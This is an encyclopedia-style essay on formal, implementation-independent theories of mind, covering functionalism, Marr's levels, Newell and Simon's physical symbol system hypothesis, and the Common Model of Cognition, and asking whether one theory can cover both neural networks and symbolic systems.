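# Formal theories of mind that do not depend on implementation, and whether one can cover both neural networks and symbolic systems

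## What it means to describe a mind apart from its hardware

A substrate-neutral description of a mind can be true of systems made of different materials or built on different computing principles. The substrate is whatever a mind runs in, such as neurons, a chip, or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Philosophers took up such descriptions in earnest in the 1960s, when digital computers gave them a working example of a process that one can specify fully without mentioning what carries it out. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and mathematics have since proposed formal versions, some for human minds only and some for anything that perceives and acts. The most ambitious aim is a single theory that covers both neural networks, which learn from examples, and symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to structured expressions, as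 a theorem prover does.

### One task, three systems

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on a five-by-five grid of floor squares. Before each action, its controller receives a full description of the floor: which squares are blocked, where the robot and the door are, and where the parcel is if the robot isn't already carrying it. The controller then makes the robot move one square in one of four directions, pick up the parcel, or put it down.

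Three controllers can do this job. The first is a rule-based planner. It has explicit rules, such as "a step north moves the robot one square north unless that square is blocked", and searches for the shortest sequence of actions that brings the parcel to the door. The second is a neural network trained on the same task. The third is a lookup table made by running the network on every possible picture and recording its answers. The table has about 545 billion rows (2²⁵ arrangements of blocked squares, times 25 places for the robot, 26 for the parcel and 25 for the door, including some combinations that make no sense). At one byte per row, it would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

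All three systems do the same job. The network and the table also have the same policy, meaning the rule that gives an agent's action for each history of what it has observed and done. Here the current picture contains everything relevant, so earlier history makes no difference. The planner's policy probably differs a little, since a trained network makes occasional mistakes on strange floors and the table repeats them all. The planner searches for an action and the table looks one up, but nobody can tell how the network arrives at one without looking inside it.

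In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) uses a much larger table to ask whether such a system belongs in the same class as the other two. Imagine programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is finite, because English has finitely many words and a typist can type only so many in an hour. A machine receives a sentence, finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line, then narrows the list again after each reply. It would reply sensibly throughout any conversation of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. On his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

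Block accepts that Martians who behaved as we do but reasoned by quite different internal methods would still be intelligent, and he thinks denying this would be chauvinism. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour. He also concedes that he has little to say about what makes up the "richness" that the machine lacks.

A network filled in the delivery table, whereas a team of people filled in Block's. On Block's reasoning, this only changes whose performance the table reproduces. Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine disqualifies it, not its inner processes. Whether or not that reply works for conversation, it cannot distinguish the delivery table from the network, because the two behave identically on every picture. Classifying them differently requires appealing to their inner processes.

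### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalism is the view that something is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. The classic statement, Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), models an organism as a probabilistic automaton, which has a set of states and a machine table. For each state *s* and each complete set of sensory inputs *i*, the table gives the probability of every next state, P(*s′* | *s*, *i*), and of every motor output, P(*o* | *s*, *i*). Nothing else about the states matters, so they could be states of neurons or, as Putnam remarks, of a system consisting of a body and a soul.

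Putnam's case against identifying pain with a brain state is empirical. A brain-state theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses when they are in pain, that would occur in any extraterrestrial able to feel pain, and that never occurs in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam grants that evolution might have converged on such a state, as it converged on nearly the same eye in octopuses and mammals. But the theory requires a physical match for every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in an octopus and a mammal. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. His argument rests on multiple realisability, the thesis that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems.

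*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) extended the point to every science above physics. Reducing a law of the form "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations" requires bridge laws that pair S₁ with a physical kind P₁ and S₂ with a physical kind P₂, plus a physical law that leads from P₁ to P₂. Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics (roughly, that bad money drives out good). Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long string of unrelated cases joined by "or", and physics has no laws about such a class. Fodor expected the same of psychology, especially because automata might one day satisfy psychological predicates without satisfying any neurological ones. He presented this as an empirical expectation and acknowledged that it could turn out to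 be wrong.

Real brains and machines may share less than Putnam and Fodor assumed. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it. Neurons do more than pass on all-or-nothing electrical signals. Gases such as nitric oxide diffuse between cells and alter their activity, non-neuronal cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections, and the timing of all this affects behaviour. A replacement part would have to reproduce much of that chemistry at the right speed. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, likewise hold that naturally occurring cases of multiple realisation are fairly uncommon. Whether something counts as a case depends partly on how finely one describes minds and brains, a point that goes back to Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*. Human and octopus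 brains look alike if one describes them as coarsely as the word "pain" describes minds, while human and octopus pains differ if one describes everything finely.

The objection is strongest against the idea that a whole human mind could run unchanged on a chip. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and carrying parcels across 25 squares is a very narrow ability. The grain problem is more awkward for a general theory of minds. By Putnam's own definitions, a system has a functional organisation only relative to a description. The network and the lookup table have the same single-state machine table if the description covers only inputs and outputs, but they differ if it includes the steps in between, because the network computes its answer layer by layer and the lookup table fetches it. Functionalism therefore can't be applied to the three test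 systems until someone chooses how detailed the description should be.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to make that choice explicit, using the example of a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it follows from rules that shoppers accept: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in separate piles, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level describes the representation and procedure the device uses. For instance, it may use Arabic numerals and add them from the right with carrying. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register,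 and a standard algorithm for noughts and crosses has run on a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". For example, wires are easy to add in a brain, where they grow in three dimensions, and harder to add on a conventional flat circuit, so the two favour different algorithms. Cao's objection is, in effect, that the coupling is much tighter in brains. The bottom level may also lump too much together. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, splits it into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment.

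Neural networks and symbolic systems might agree at one of Marr's levels and differ at another. The planner and the network solve the same problem, so one computational-level account fits both, apart from the network's mistakes, but they may still differ at the algorithmic level. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, defend a large-scale version of this view. Modern networks train on data that symbolic systems generated, such as computer code, mathematics and natural language. A symbolic system can therefore be the right account of the problem that a network (or a person) is solving, even if a different kind of mechanism approximates the solution. They leave open how different the mechanism is. A network might implement a traditional symbolic system or work without symbols, and they expect the answer to be somewhere in between.

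Griffiths and colleagues also warn that a formalism does not determine the level at which it describes a mind, and this applies to every formal theory of mind. Someone who uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, may mean that it defines the best answer to a problem, or that people run through hypotheses in their heads and apply the rule to each. Behaviour that fits the formula supports the first reading far more directly than the second.

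Marr told algorithms apart by their errors, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or starved of information. This method can distinguish the planner from the network, but the network and its table make identical errors, so a researcher has to examine the machinery to tell them apart. For large language models, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends work at all three levels. It notes that work at the top level has an advantage over the study of brains, because engineers know the objective they trained the model on and can reason from it to the model's behaviour.

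### The four parts of a theory

A substrate-neutral theory has four parts, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. The first is a language for writing descriptions. The second is an implementation relation, the rule for when a physical system, or a lower-level model of it, realises an abstract description. The third is a scope, the set of systems the theory is about, and the fourth is a set of claims about those systems.

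Putnam's hypothesis about pain has all four elements. The language is machine tables. A system realises a machine table when it has distinct states that follow the table's probabilities. The scope is organisms capable of feeling pain, and Putnam excludes swarms of bees by requiring that no such organism can be divided into parts that each have the right kind of organisation. The claim is that every organism in scope has a certain kind of organisation, and is in pain exactly when some of its inputs fall in a certain set. Putnam does not define this kind precisely, but suggests that it includes something like a preference ordering, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for damage.

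The implementation relation is the weak part of such a theory. Putnam observes in passing that "Everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description," which makes it empty to say that creatures in pain are automata. He later argued that every system implements every automaton. A triviality result is an argument or proof that, under a given implementation relation, almost every system realises almost every description. If one succeeds, the theory fails to distinguish a brain from a rock, even if its language is good and its claims are well chosen.

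### Required, derived and observed features

A world model is information in an agent that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. The planner has one, written out in its rules. Whether all capable agents have one is an open question. Some theories make a world model a required feature, so they don't cover systems without one. In others it is a derived feature, meaning there is a proof that any agent meeting certain other assumptions, such as reliably reaching many kinds of goal, must contain one. Researchers can also treat it as an observed feature by checking whether particular systems have one.

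The lookup table illustrates a difficulty with observation. Its rows list actions but no predictions. Yet a reader who sees that it lists "north" wherever the only open path to the parcel leads north can work out what the action "north" does. Whether that information is in the table or inferred by the reader depends on the implementation relation.

If a theory defines agents as having world models, finding world models in agents does not support the theory. If a researcher examines a hundred agents and finds a world model in each, the definition guaranteed that result. If the researcher finds none in a capable system, a defender of the theory can correctly answer that the system is not an agent in the theory's sense. Block makes a similar complaint about defining intelligence as passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Under that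 definition the test cannot be wrong, so it is absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent. One can still criticise the choice of definition for making the theory's scope useless if it excludes most of the systems that people care about.

A theory that derives features of a mind is at more risk from evidence, though indirectly, because no observation can refute a valid proof. If a capable agent had no world model, either the agent would violate one of the proof's assumptions or the implementation relation would be identifying the wrong thing. Both discoveries would limit how useful the theorem is.

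One theory can require a feature that another derives. *Ground of Agency/Mindness*, a set of notes on how to define agents, describes the standard agent of decision theory as a triple: probabilistic beliefs, a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), and a policy that maximises expected utility. Some discussions of advanced AI assume this triple. However, theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern, by Savage, and by Jeffrey and Bolker derive the utility function from conditions on preferences, such as the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorems show only that an agent that meets the conditions chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, not that it has a utility function stored inside it.

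### Why a language cannot be refuted

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, held that adopting a linguistic framework is a practical decision, which depends on how expedient or fruitful the framework is for its purpose. The framework itself is neither true nor false, because adopting it asserts nothing.

The language of policies, for example, describes an agent only by its actions, so the network and the table get the same description. Someone who thinks the difference between them matters has a reason to want a richer language, but that view doesn't contradict anything in this one. A claim made in the language, however, can be refuted. One network that blunders into a dead end would refute the claim that every network trained on the delivery task ends up with the planner's policy. Karl Popper held that what makes a theory scientific is that it is falsifiable, meaning that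 some possible observation would contradict it. A universal claim is falsifiable because a single true report of a counterexample entails that the claim is false.

Falsifying a theory then depends on the report of what was observed. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes the difficulties with this, several of them from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Observations rely on instruments, and instruments rely on theories that scientists have agreed not to question for the moment. Falsification then becomes a community's decision to reject a hypothesis, which is weaker than disproof. The search for world models in neural networks faces the same difficulty. Researchers often look for one with a probe, a small program that they train to read some fact, such as which squares are blocked, from the network's internal activity. If the probe fails, the network may lack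 the information, or may hold it in a form that this probe cannot read.

Lakatos concluded that scientists should judge whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, scientists change the belt. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) describes the core as a testable theory that scientists have decided not to let anyone refute. The programme itself can still be criticised. It is progressive if it keeps anticipating new facts and degenerating if it does not, and *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) points out that one still has to test predictions to know which. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) defends neural-network models of the brain as a programme in this sense, to be judged over time rather than as one hypothesis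 that a single experiment could refute.

A protected core makes a claim about the world and could be false, but it is easy to mistake for a language because neither is abandoned after a single failed prediction. Theories of cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed parts of a mind and how they are connected, have drawn this suspicion. Cooper (2006), in *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes*, reports the charge that they resemble frameworks or belief systems more than scientific theories. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, replied that they are research programmes in Lakatos's sense. Cooper thinks Newell's own architecture followed Lakatos's principles only loosely, a view he repeats in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007). Newell's defence is therefore fair in principle, but a programme needs a record of predictions to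 justify it.

### Two kinds of incompleteness

A theory of mind can be incomplete in coverage or in content. It is incomplete in coverage if it leaves out some minds, as a theory of pain that mentions neurons would if a creature without neurons could be in pain. It is incomplete in content if it leaves out important facts about the minds it covers. For example, an account of the three test systems by their policies covers all of them but omits that one searches and another retrieves.

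Widening a theory's scope usually leaves fewer substantial truths that hold for every system it covers, while adding detail usually excludes some systems. Omitting detail is not always a fault. Economics, for example, loses nothing by leaving out the chemistry of banknotes. Whether a theory can leave out search and retrieval depends on what one wants to predict. Neither is needed to predict the robot's next move on this floor. But if the owner moves the robot to a floor of 36 squares, the planner can still search for a move, while the table has no row for the new floor.

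### Why agent foundations wants such a theory

Agent foundations is the study of what agents are in general. Much of the interest in it comes from concern about the safety of future AI systems, whose designs are not yet known. A result about everything that pursues goals competently would still apply after engineers replace the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, while a result about transformers may not. Putnam similarly hoped that the laws of psychology might hold across species.

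A theory meant to apply to unfamiliar machines cannot define its scope by listing known designs. It also needs an implementation relation that people can apply to those machines. Features that the theory derives are more useful than features it requires, especially if they follow from something observable from outside, such as how well a system performs. If a theory requires a utility function, for example, people must show that a new system has one before they can apply the theory to it.

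It is also unsettled which systems the theory should cover. *Ground of Agency/Mindness* lists several alternatives to the decision-theoretic triple. One starts from self-maintenance, the way a thing preserves its own constitution as its surroundings change. Another starts from the capacity to think, understand and learn. The choice determines whether the delivery robot's controllers count as agents. None of them maintains itself, and none learns once the engineers have stopped training the network. But all three, including the table, are agents if agency means acting roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

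## The physical symbol system hypothesis and the Common Model of Cognition

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture (published in 1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called this the physical symbol system hypothesis and offered it as a law about every generally intelligent system, whether a person or a machine. They likened it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, two other short, qualitative claims that guided what researchers looked for before anyone could supply the details.

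### Symbols, expressions and processes

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. The symbols in an expression are physically related, for example by being next to each other. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. In the delivery robot's planner, "robot at row 2, column 3" designates the robot's position because the planner uses the expression to make choices that depend on where the robot is. A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. The planner interprets "move north" by making the robot move north or, during a search, by recording the position that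 would result.

Newell and Simon add five requirements:

1. A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever.
2. For every process of which the machine is capable, some expression designates it.
3. The machine has processes for creating any expression and for changing any expression in arbitrary ways.
4. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions that the machine can hold is essentially unbounded.

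The symbols in a complex expression and the relations between them determine what the expression designates. Physical symbol systems therefore require concept composition, and Fodor and Pylyshyn later argued that thought requires it too.

The planner falls slightly short of these standards because it has no expression for its own search procedure and cannot rewrite it. The general-purpose computer that runs it qualifies, if we ignore its finite memory. The lookup table never creates or changes an expression, so it is not a symbol system. It is hard to tell from the network's design whether its internal activity contains anything like expressions. None of these controllers can confirm or refute the necessity claim, because delivering parcels across 25 squares is not general intelligent action. Newell and Simon use that phrase only for behaviour as broad in scope as a human's, which suits the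 system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

### Sufficient and necessary

Newell and Simon claim that a physical symbol system is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence. Sufficient means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to exhibit general intelligence, and necessary means that anything with general intelligence will "prove upon analysis" to be such a system. One claim could be true without the other, just as aeroplanes are sufficient for flight but, as birds show, not necessary.

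As evidence for sufficiency, Newell and Simon cited the progress of chess programs. Playing legally was an achievement for the early ones, but within ten or fifteen years their successors were competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychologists who had recorded volunteers thinking aloud as they solved problems, and used the transcripts to build programs that imitated their steps, such as the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of competing theories as evidence, because behaviourism and Gestalt psychology had never shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and both were so vague that they could easily be reinterpreted as symbol processing.

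Having symbols is therefore an observed feature of intelligent systems. Newell and Simon call the hypothesis an empirical generalisation and say they know of no way to prove it by logic.

Newell and Simon recognise intelligence by its effects, so a lookup table could in principle refute their claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system. A version of Block's conversation machine that coped with every real situation would be generally intelligent by their definition, but would hardly process symbols at all. Nobody could build one, because it would need an astronomical number of entries. The necessity claim is more plausible when restricted to systems with limited memory and time, and these limits are central to the rest of their lecture. For example, checkmate is easy to recognise, but no known procedure generates only winning moves, so a chess player has to generate candidate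 moves and judge which are worth pursuing. Newell and Simon thought that symbol systems solve problems by this kind of selective search.

### The knowledge level

One can often predict what a system will do without knowing anything about its symbols. The symbol level describes a computer system's programs and data structures. In *The Knowledge Level* (a 1980 address, published as a journal article in 1982), Newell argued that computer systems have another level of description immediately above this one, at which an agent has only goals, possible actions and knowledge. Newell's law of behaviour for this level is the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

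Suppose the delivery robot is carrying the parcel, the door is to the north, and every other neighbouring square is blocked. If we assume that the controller knows the floor and has the goal of reaching the door, we can predict that the robot will step north. The prediction is the same for the planner, the network and the lookup table, as long as they work correctly. Like Marr's computational level, the knowledge level omits how a system arrives at its action. It also does not determine which of two equally good routes the robot will take.

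The symbol level realises the knowledge level by storing structures that encode the knowledge and running processes that extract it. The planner stores the blocked squares and the effects of each action, and its search uses them to work out which action to take. Extraction can fail, as it does in chess. The rules determine which moves win from any position, so a player who knows them has, in one sense, all the knowledge needed for perfect play, but nobody can work out the consequences in time. Explaining a player's mistakes therefore requires the symbol level, and Newell accepted that knowledge-level descriptions would be incomplete in this way.

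This implementation relation is loose. If observers can choose goals freely, they can describe even a stone as having the goal of lying still and achieving it. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, makes the relation stricter by asking whether the principle of rationality can predict a system's behaviour. He also distinguishes learning that changes a system's knowledge-level description from learning that only makes the system more efficient. A planner that saves its old routes gets faster but gains no knowledge, because it could already work out those routes. The delivery network acquires new abilities during training, but the principle of rationality does not predict what it will do on a floor unlike any it trained on.

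### The Common Model of Cognition

A cognitive architecture provides the machinery for using knowledge. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* describes how the Soar architecture, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, acquires, stores, retrieves and uses knowledge of skills, facts and past events. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere published a summary of what Soar had in common with two other architectures: ACT-R, which psychologists use to model the timing and errors of human performance, and Sigma, which Rosenbloom built on probabilistic networks. They left other questions open and called the result a standard model of the mind, after the standard model of particle physics. It later became the Common Model of Cognition.

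*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes the Common Model as an abstract consensus model of human-like minds. Its scope is much narrower than that of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which covers anything with general intelligence. The Common Model requires the five components below. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, matches them to the brain regions listed.

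| Component | What it does | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holds the information in current use | Prefrontal cortex |
| Procedural memory | Holds skills and selects what to do next | Basal ganglia |
| Declarative memory | Holds facts and past experiences | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Perception | Brings in information about the surroundings | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortices |
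| Motor | Carries out actions | Motor cortex |

The long-term memories contain symbol structures that have numbers attached. In ACT-R, a fact has an activation, which affects how easily the system can recall it, and a rule has a utility, which reflects how well it has worked before. Newell and Simon's definition has no such numbers. The Common Model is a hybrid in which statistics help determine which symbols the system uses.

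The components work in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. Suppose a person, working roughly as ACT-R describes, is carrying the parcel and comes to a blocked square. Working memory holds the goal of reaching the door, the person's position, and the perceived fact that the way north is blocked. Procedural memory compares its rules with these contents, and two rules match. One is for stepping east, and the other is for trying to remember whether there is a way round to the west. The second rule is selected because it has the higher utility. It places a request in working memory, which ends the cycle.

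Declarative memory then searches for a matching fact, favouring those with high activation. If it returns "the west side is a dead end", that fact enters working memory. A later cycle then selects a step east, and the motor component starts the movement. The step takes perhaps half a second, long enough for about ten more cycles. The model has no planning module, because planning in the model is a long series of such cycles, each with one deliberate choice.

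### How much the architectures agree

In Soar's version of this cycle, several rules can fire together to propose and compare options before it selects one. When Soar can't choose, it opens a substate, a temporary workspace for resolving the impasse. ACT-R has no equivalent. Each ACT-R buffer holds one item, whereas Soar's working memory has no limit. Bello and Bringsjord argue in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* that matching boxes and arrows on a diagram do not show that such systems have converged.

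They ask Laird and colleagues for proofs, starting with primary-school arithmetic. Laird and colleagues would write the statement that any number multiplied by 1 equals itself in the notations of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, as φ_A, φ_So and φ_Si. They would then show that the three formulas are true in exactly the same mathematical structures, or that each can be derived from the others (φ_A ⊣⊢ φ_So ⊣⊢ φ_Si). Showing instead that programs in the three architectures compute the same function would not be an easy alternative, because no general procedure can decide whether programs do so.

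The proofs would establish less than Bello and Bringsjord suggest. They would show that the architectures can represent the same things, but the Common Model mainly describes how architectures operate. Two architectures could express the same arithmetic and still recall it at different speeds, or choose actions by different rules.

They also complain that the model's content is incomplete because it omits consciousness. If conscious information is whatever is available to the whole system, ACT-R would be conscious of far less at any moment than Soar. They suggest that Laird and colleagues either add an account of consciousness or claim only to model the structure and process of basic cognition, which is what the model covers.

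### The brain-imaging test

The Common Model describes functions, but it makes predictions about brains once someone assigns each function to a region. Stocco, Sibert and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, tested it on brain scans of 200 people who had performed seven tasks covering a broad range of mental abilities. They assigned each component to a brain region and translated the model's pathways into predictions about which regions influence which others. They then compared it with six rivals from neuroscience, three of them hierarchies and three hub-and-spoke arrangements, in which one central region communicates with the rest. A Bayesian comparison favoured the Common Model by a wide margin on every task and on all of them together.

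Follow-up studies also support the Common Model. Sibert, Hake and Stocco found that it also outperformed six alternatives on scans of people who were resting. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, inferred a network of connections from the task scans instead of starting with a model, and found that it shared many connections with the Common Model. This is a useful check, although it reuses the same data.

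The model could have lost these comparisons, so its wins are evidence for it. But beating six rivals does not prove it correct, since a seventh might do better. (Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom also co-wrote the paper reporting the main test.) The scans tested only part of the theory. They track changes in blood oxygen over seconds, far too slowly to reveal a 50-millisecond cycle, and they cannot show whether the memories contain symbols.

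A neural network with the same five parts and the same connections would presumably pass equally well, and Ororbia and Kelly designed one in *A Neuro-Mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition*. Its working and declarative memories follow MINERVA 2, a 1986 model of human memory. Each compares a cue *p* with every stored pattern *m*ᵢ and returns a blend, Σᵢ (*p*·*m*ᵢ)ᵇ *m*ᵢ, where *p*·*m*ᵢ measures similarity. A large exponent *b* (they use 100) gives the closest matches nearly all the weight. Replacing the power with an exponential and scaling the weights to sum to one gives the formula that a transformer's attention layer uses to combine information from different words. Neural and symbolic systems can therefore share the Common Model's layout, but only if its "symbol structures" may be patterns of numbers like these.

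### Whether the model risks enough

Well before the imaging results, critics complained that the Common Model was too hard to refute. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) argues that the analogy with particle physics fails because the mind has no obvious symmetry laws to make the model predictive, and because researchers have not agreed on a list of elements or a level of detail. Granger, Bowen and colleagues add in *Elemental Cognitive Acts, and Their Architecture* that nobody has specified what "human-like" means. Without a specification, no observation can refute the claim that a candidate mind is human-like.

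Granger and colleagues also want cognitive theories to be tested against evidence at every scale, as theories in physics are. For instance, people identify a robin as a bird faster than as a robin, and each more specific category adds about 100 milliseconds. Granger and colleagues think an architecture should explain that delay, not merely be consistent with it. This demand is fair, because a good theory excludes behaviour that never occurs, and an architecture that can model any pattern of delays gains little support from matching the one people show.

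The imaging study addresses some of this by tying the model to a pattern of influence between brain regions. Even so, a defender could have blamed a bad result on the choice of regions and kept the model. *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* argues that such flexibility need not discredit a research programme if it has rules about which assumptions to protect and which to revise. The problem is worse for machines, because a language model has no brain regions to scan, so the imaging study can't help determine whether one is human-like.

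### Language models and the necessity claim

Newell and Simon's necessity claim is not restricted to human-like minds, so it applies directly to the language models of 2026. Engineers trained these networks to predict text, and then to produce answers that score well, by adjusting billions of numbers, without designing them as symbol systems.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's language model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes Lean as reducing the need for repeated checking by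 hand. Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the conjecture (Loeffler and Stoll, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). The day after the release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). On one reading, such results refute the necessity claim because they show that a system nobody built out of symbols and rules can reason at the highest level. They also remove one of Newell and Simon's original arguments, since neural networks are now a specific and successful rival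 to symbol processing.

The refutation needs two further assumptions. The first is that language models act sensibly across the range of situations that people face, since a single proof, however difficult, is not general intelligent action. The second is that the network counts as the intelligent system by itself. Lean is clearly a symbolic system, and according to the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way. If the system that found the proof includes either Lean or Alpöge, then on Newell and Simon's view it contains a symbol system.

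The opposite reading is that the trained network itself contains a symbol system. The hypothesis's original wording already allowed this, because a system can "prove upon analysis" to be a symbol system even if nobody built the symbols in on purpose. Newell and Simon made the same claim about people, whose brains have no visible symbols either. Griffiths and colleagues argue that it is still an open question how closely the internal workings of modern networks resemble traditional symbolic systems.

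But this reading is empty if its only defense is that Claude runs on general-purpose computers, which are physical symbol systems. By that argument, every program would confirm the hypothesis, including the lookup table. According to the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau identified a similar problem. If any signal counts as a symbol, the hypothesis means little more than that intelligence can be digital. Newell and Simon had faulted older psychological theories for being vague enough to reinterpret as symbol processing, and calling whatever turns up in a network a symbol makes their own hypothesis vague in the same way.

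To stay falsifiable, the claim that networks contain symbol systems has to specify whether it is about the network alone or the network together with the text it writes. Written text already has many of the required properties: it lasts until someone deletes it, it can describe procedures that the model then carries out, and files can extend it almost without limit. A defender who relies on the text has to accept that a generally intelligent model that reasons without writing anything down would be a counterexample.

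If the symbols are inside the network, the defender has to say in advance which patterns of activity count as symbols and how they combine into expressions. Changing the pattern that supposedly designates an object should change the model's behaviour towards that object, in both new and familiar expressions. The model should also be able to give something an arbitrary new name and use it consistently, hold an expression until a process changes it, and follow expressions that designate its own processes. The same method must find no symbol system in the lookup table. If it also finds none in a generally intelligent network, the necessity claim is false for that definition of a symbol. Showing that a network carries out a given set of steps requires an implementation relation for algorithms, which is a separate problem.

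### Applying the Common Model to language-model agents

Engineers now give language models memory, tools and instructions that let them work through long tasks. The resulting agents look more like a cognitive architecture than a bare network does. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) matches the Common Model to four parts of a typical agent: declarative memory to the agent's memory, perception and motor systems to its tools, goal selection and planning to its planning component, and the decision cycle to its control flow, which determines which step runs next. The paper treats having these parts as insufficient, and proposes behavioural measurements to indicate whether an agent uses them coherently.

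The match is only partial. Agents often have a separate planning component, while the Common Model has no planning module and explains planning by repeated cycles. A single step of an agent may also be a call to a language model that writes a page of reasoning, far more than a person does in one 50-millisecond cycle. An engineer could therefore adopt every part of the layout and still build a system that works quite differently from a human mind.

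Other researchers use the older work as a source of designs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that many cognitive models already break a problem into separate processes that run in a fixed order, which is also how engineers build agents. One can keep the order and let a language model perform each process. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a symbolic Soar agent makes the decisions and uses a language model to translate between English and Soar's symbols and to supply common-sense knowledge. The researchers had done little to connect the language model to their simulated robot at that point, so the design was mostly a proposal.

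These projects show that the Common Model is useful to engineers, which is the kind of success Carnap expected of a good framework. But they do not test it as a theory. If an agent with a quite different layout outperformed all of them, Laird and colleagues could correctly reply that it was not a human-like mind. Newell and Simon could not, because their claim covers every system with general intelligence.

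## Whether a mind must be able to combine concepts

Concept composition means combining known concepts into new thoughts according to a structure, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts but different meanings. Newell and Simon made it part of the definition of a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn made it a test for every theory of mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that people can think as they do only because their thoughts have parts, and that a neural network either lacks such parts or merely implements a symbolic system. If they are right, a theory that covers both kinds of system is really a theory of symbolic systems, and neural networks are one way to implement them.

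### The argument from productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the claim that thought is productive, meaning that a person can in principle think an unlimited number of different thoughts. A finite brain can't store them all separately, so it must build them from a finite stock of parts. Nobody lives long enough to demonstrate an unlimited ability, and David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who modelled the mind with neural networks, doubted that it is essential to human thought. They pointed out that people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory. Pencil and paper often help, which suggests that people know the rules but lack the memory to apply them. People also have no trouble with some nested sentences, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built.

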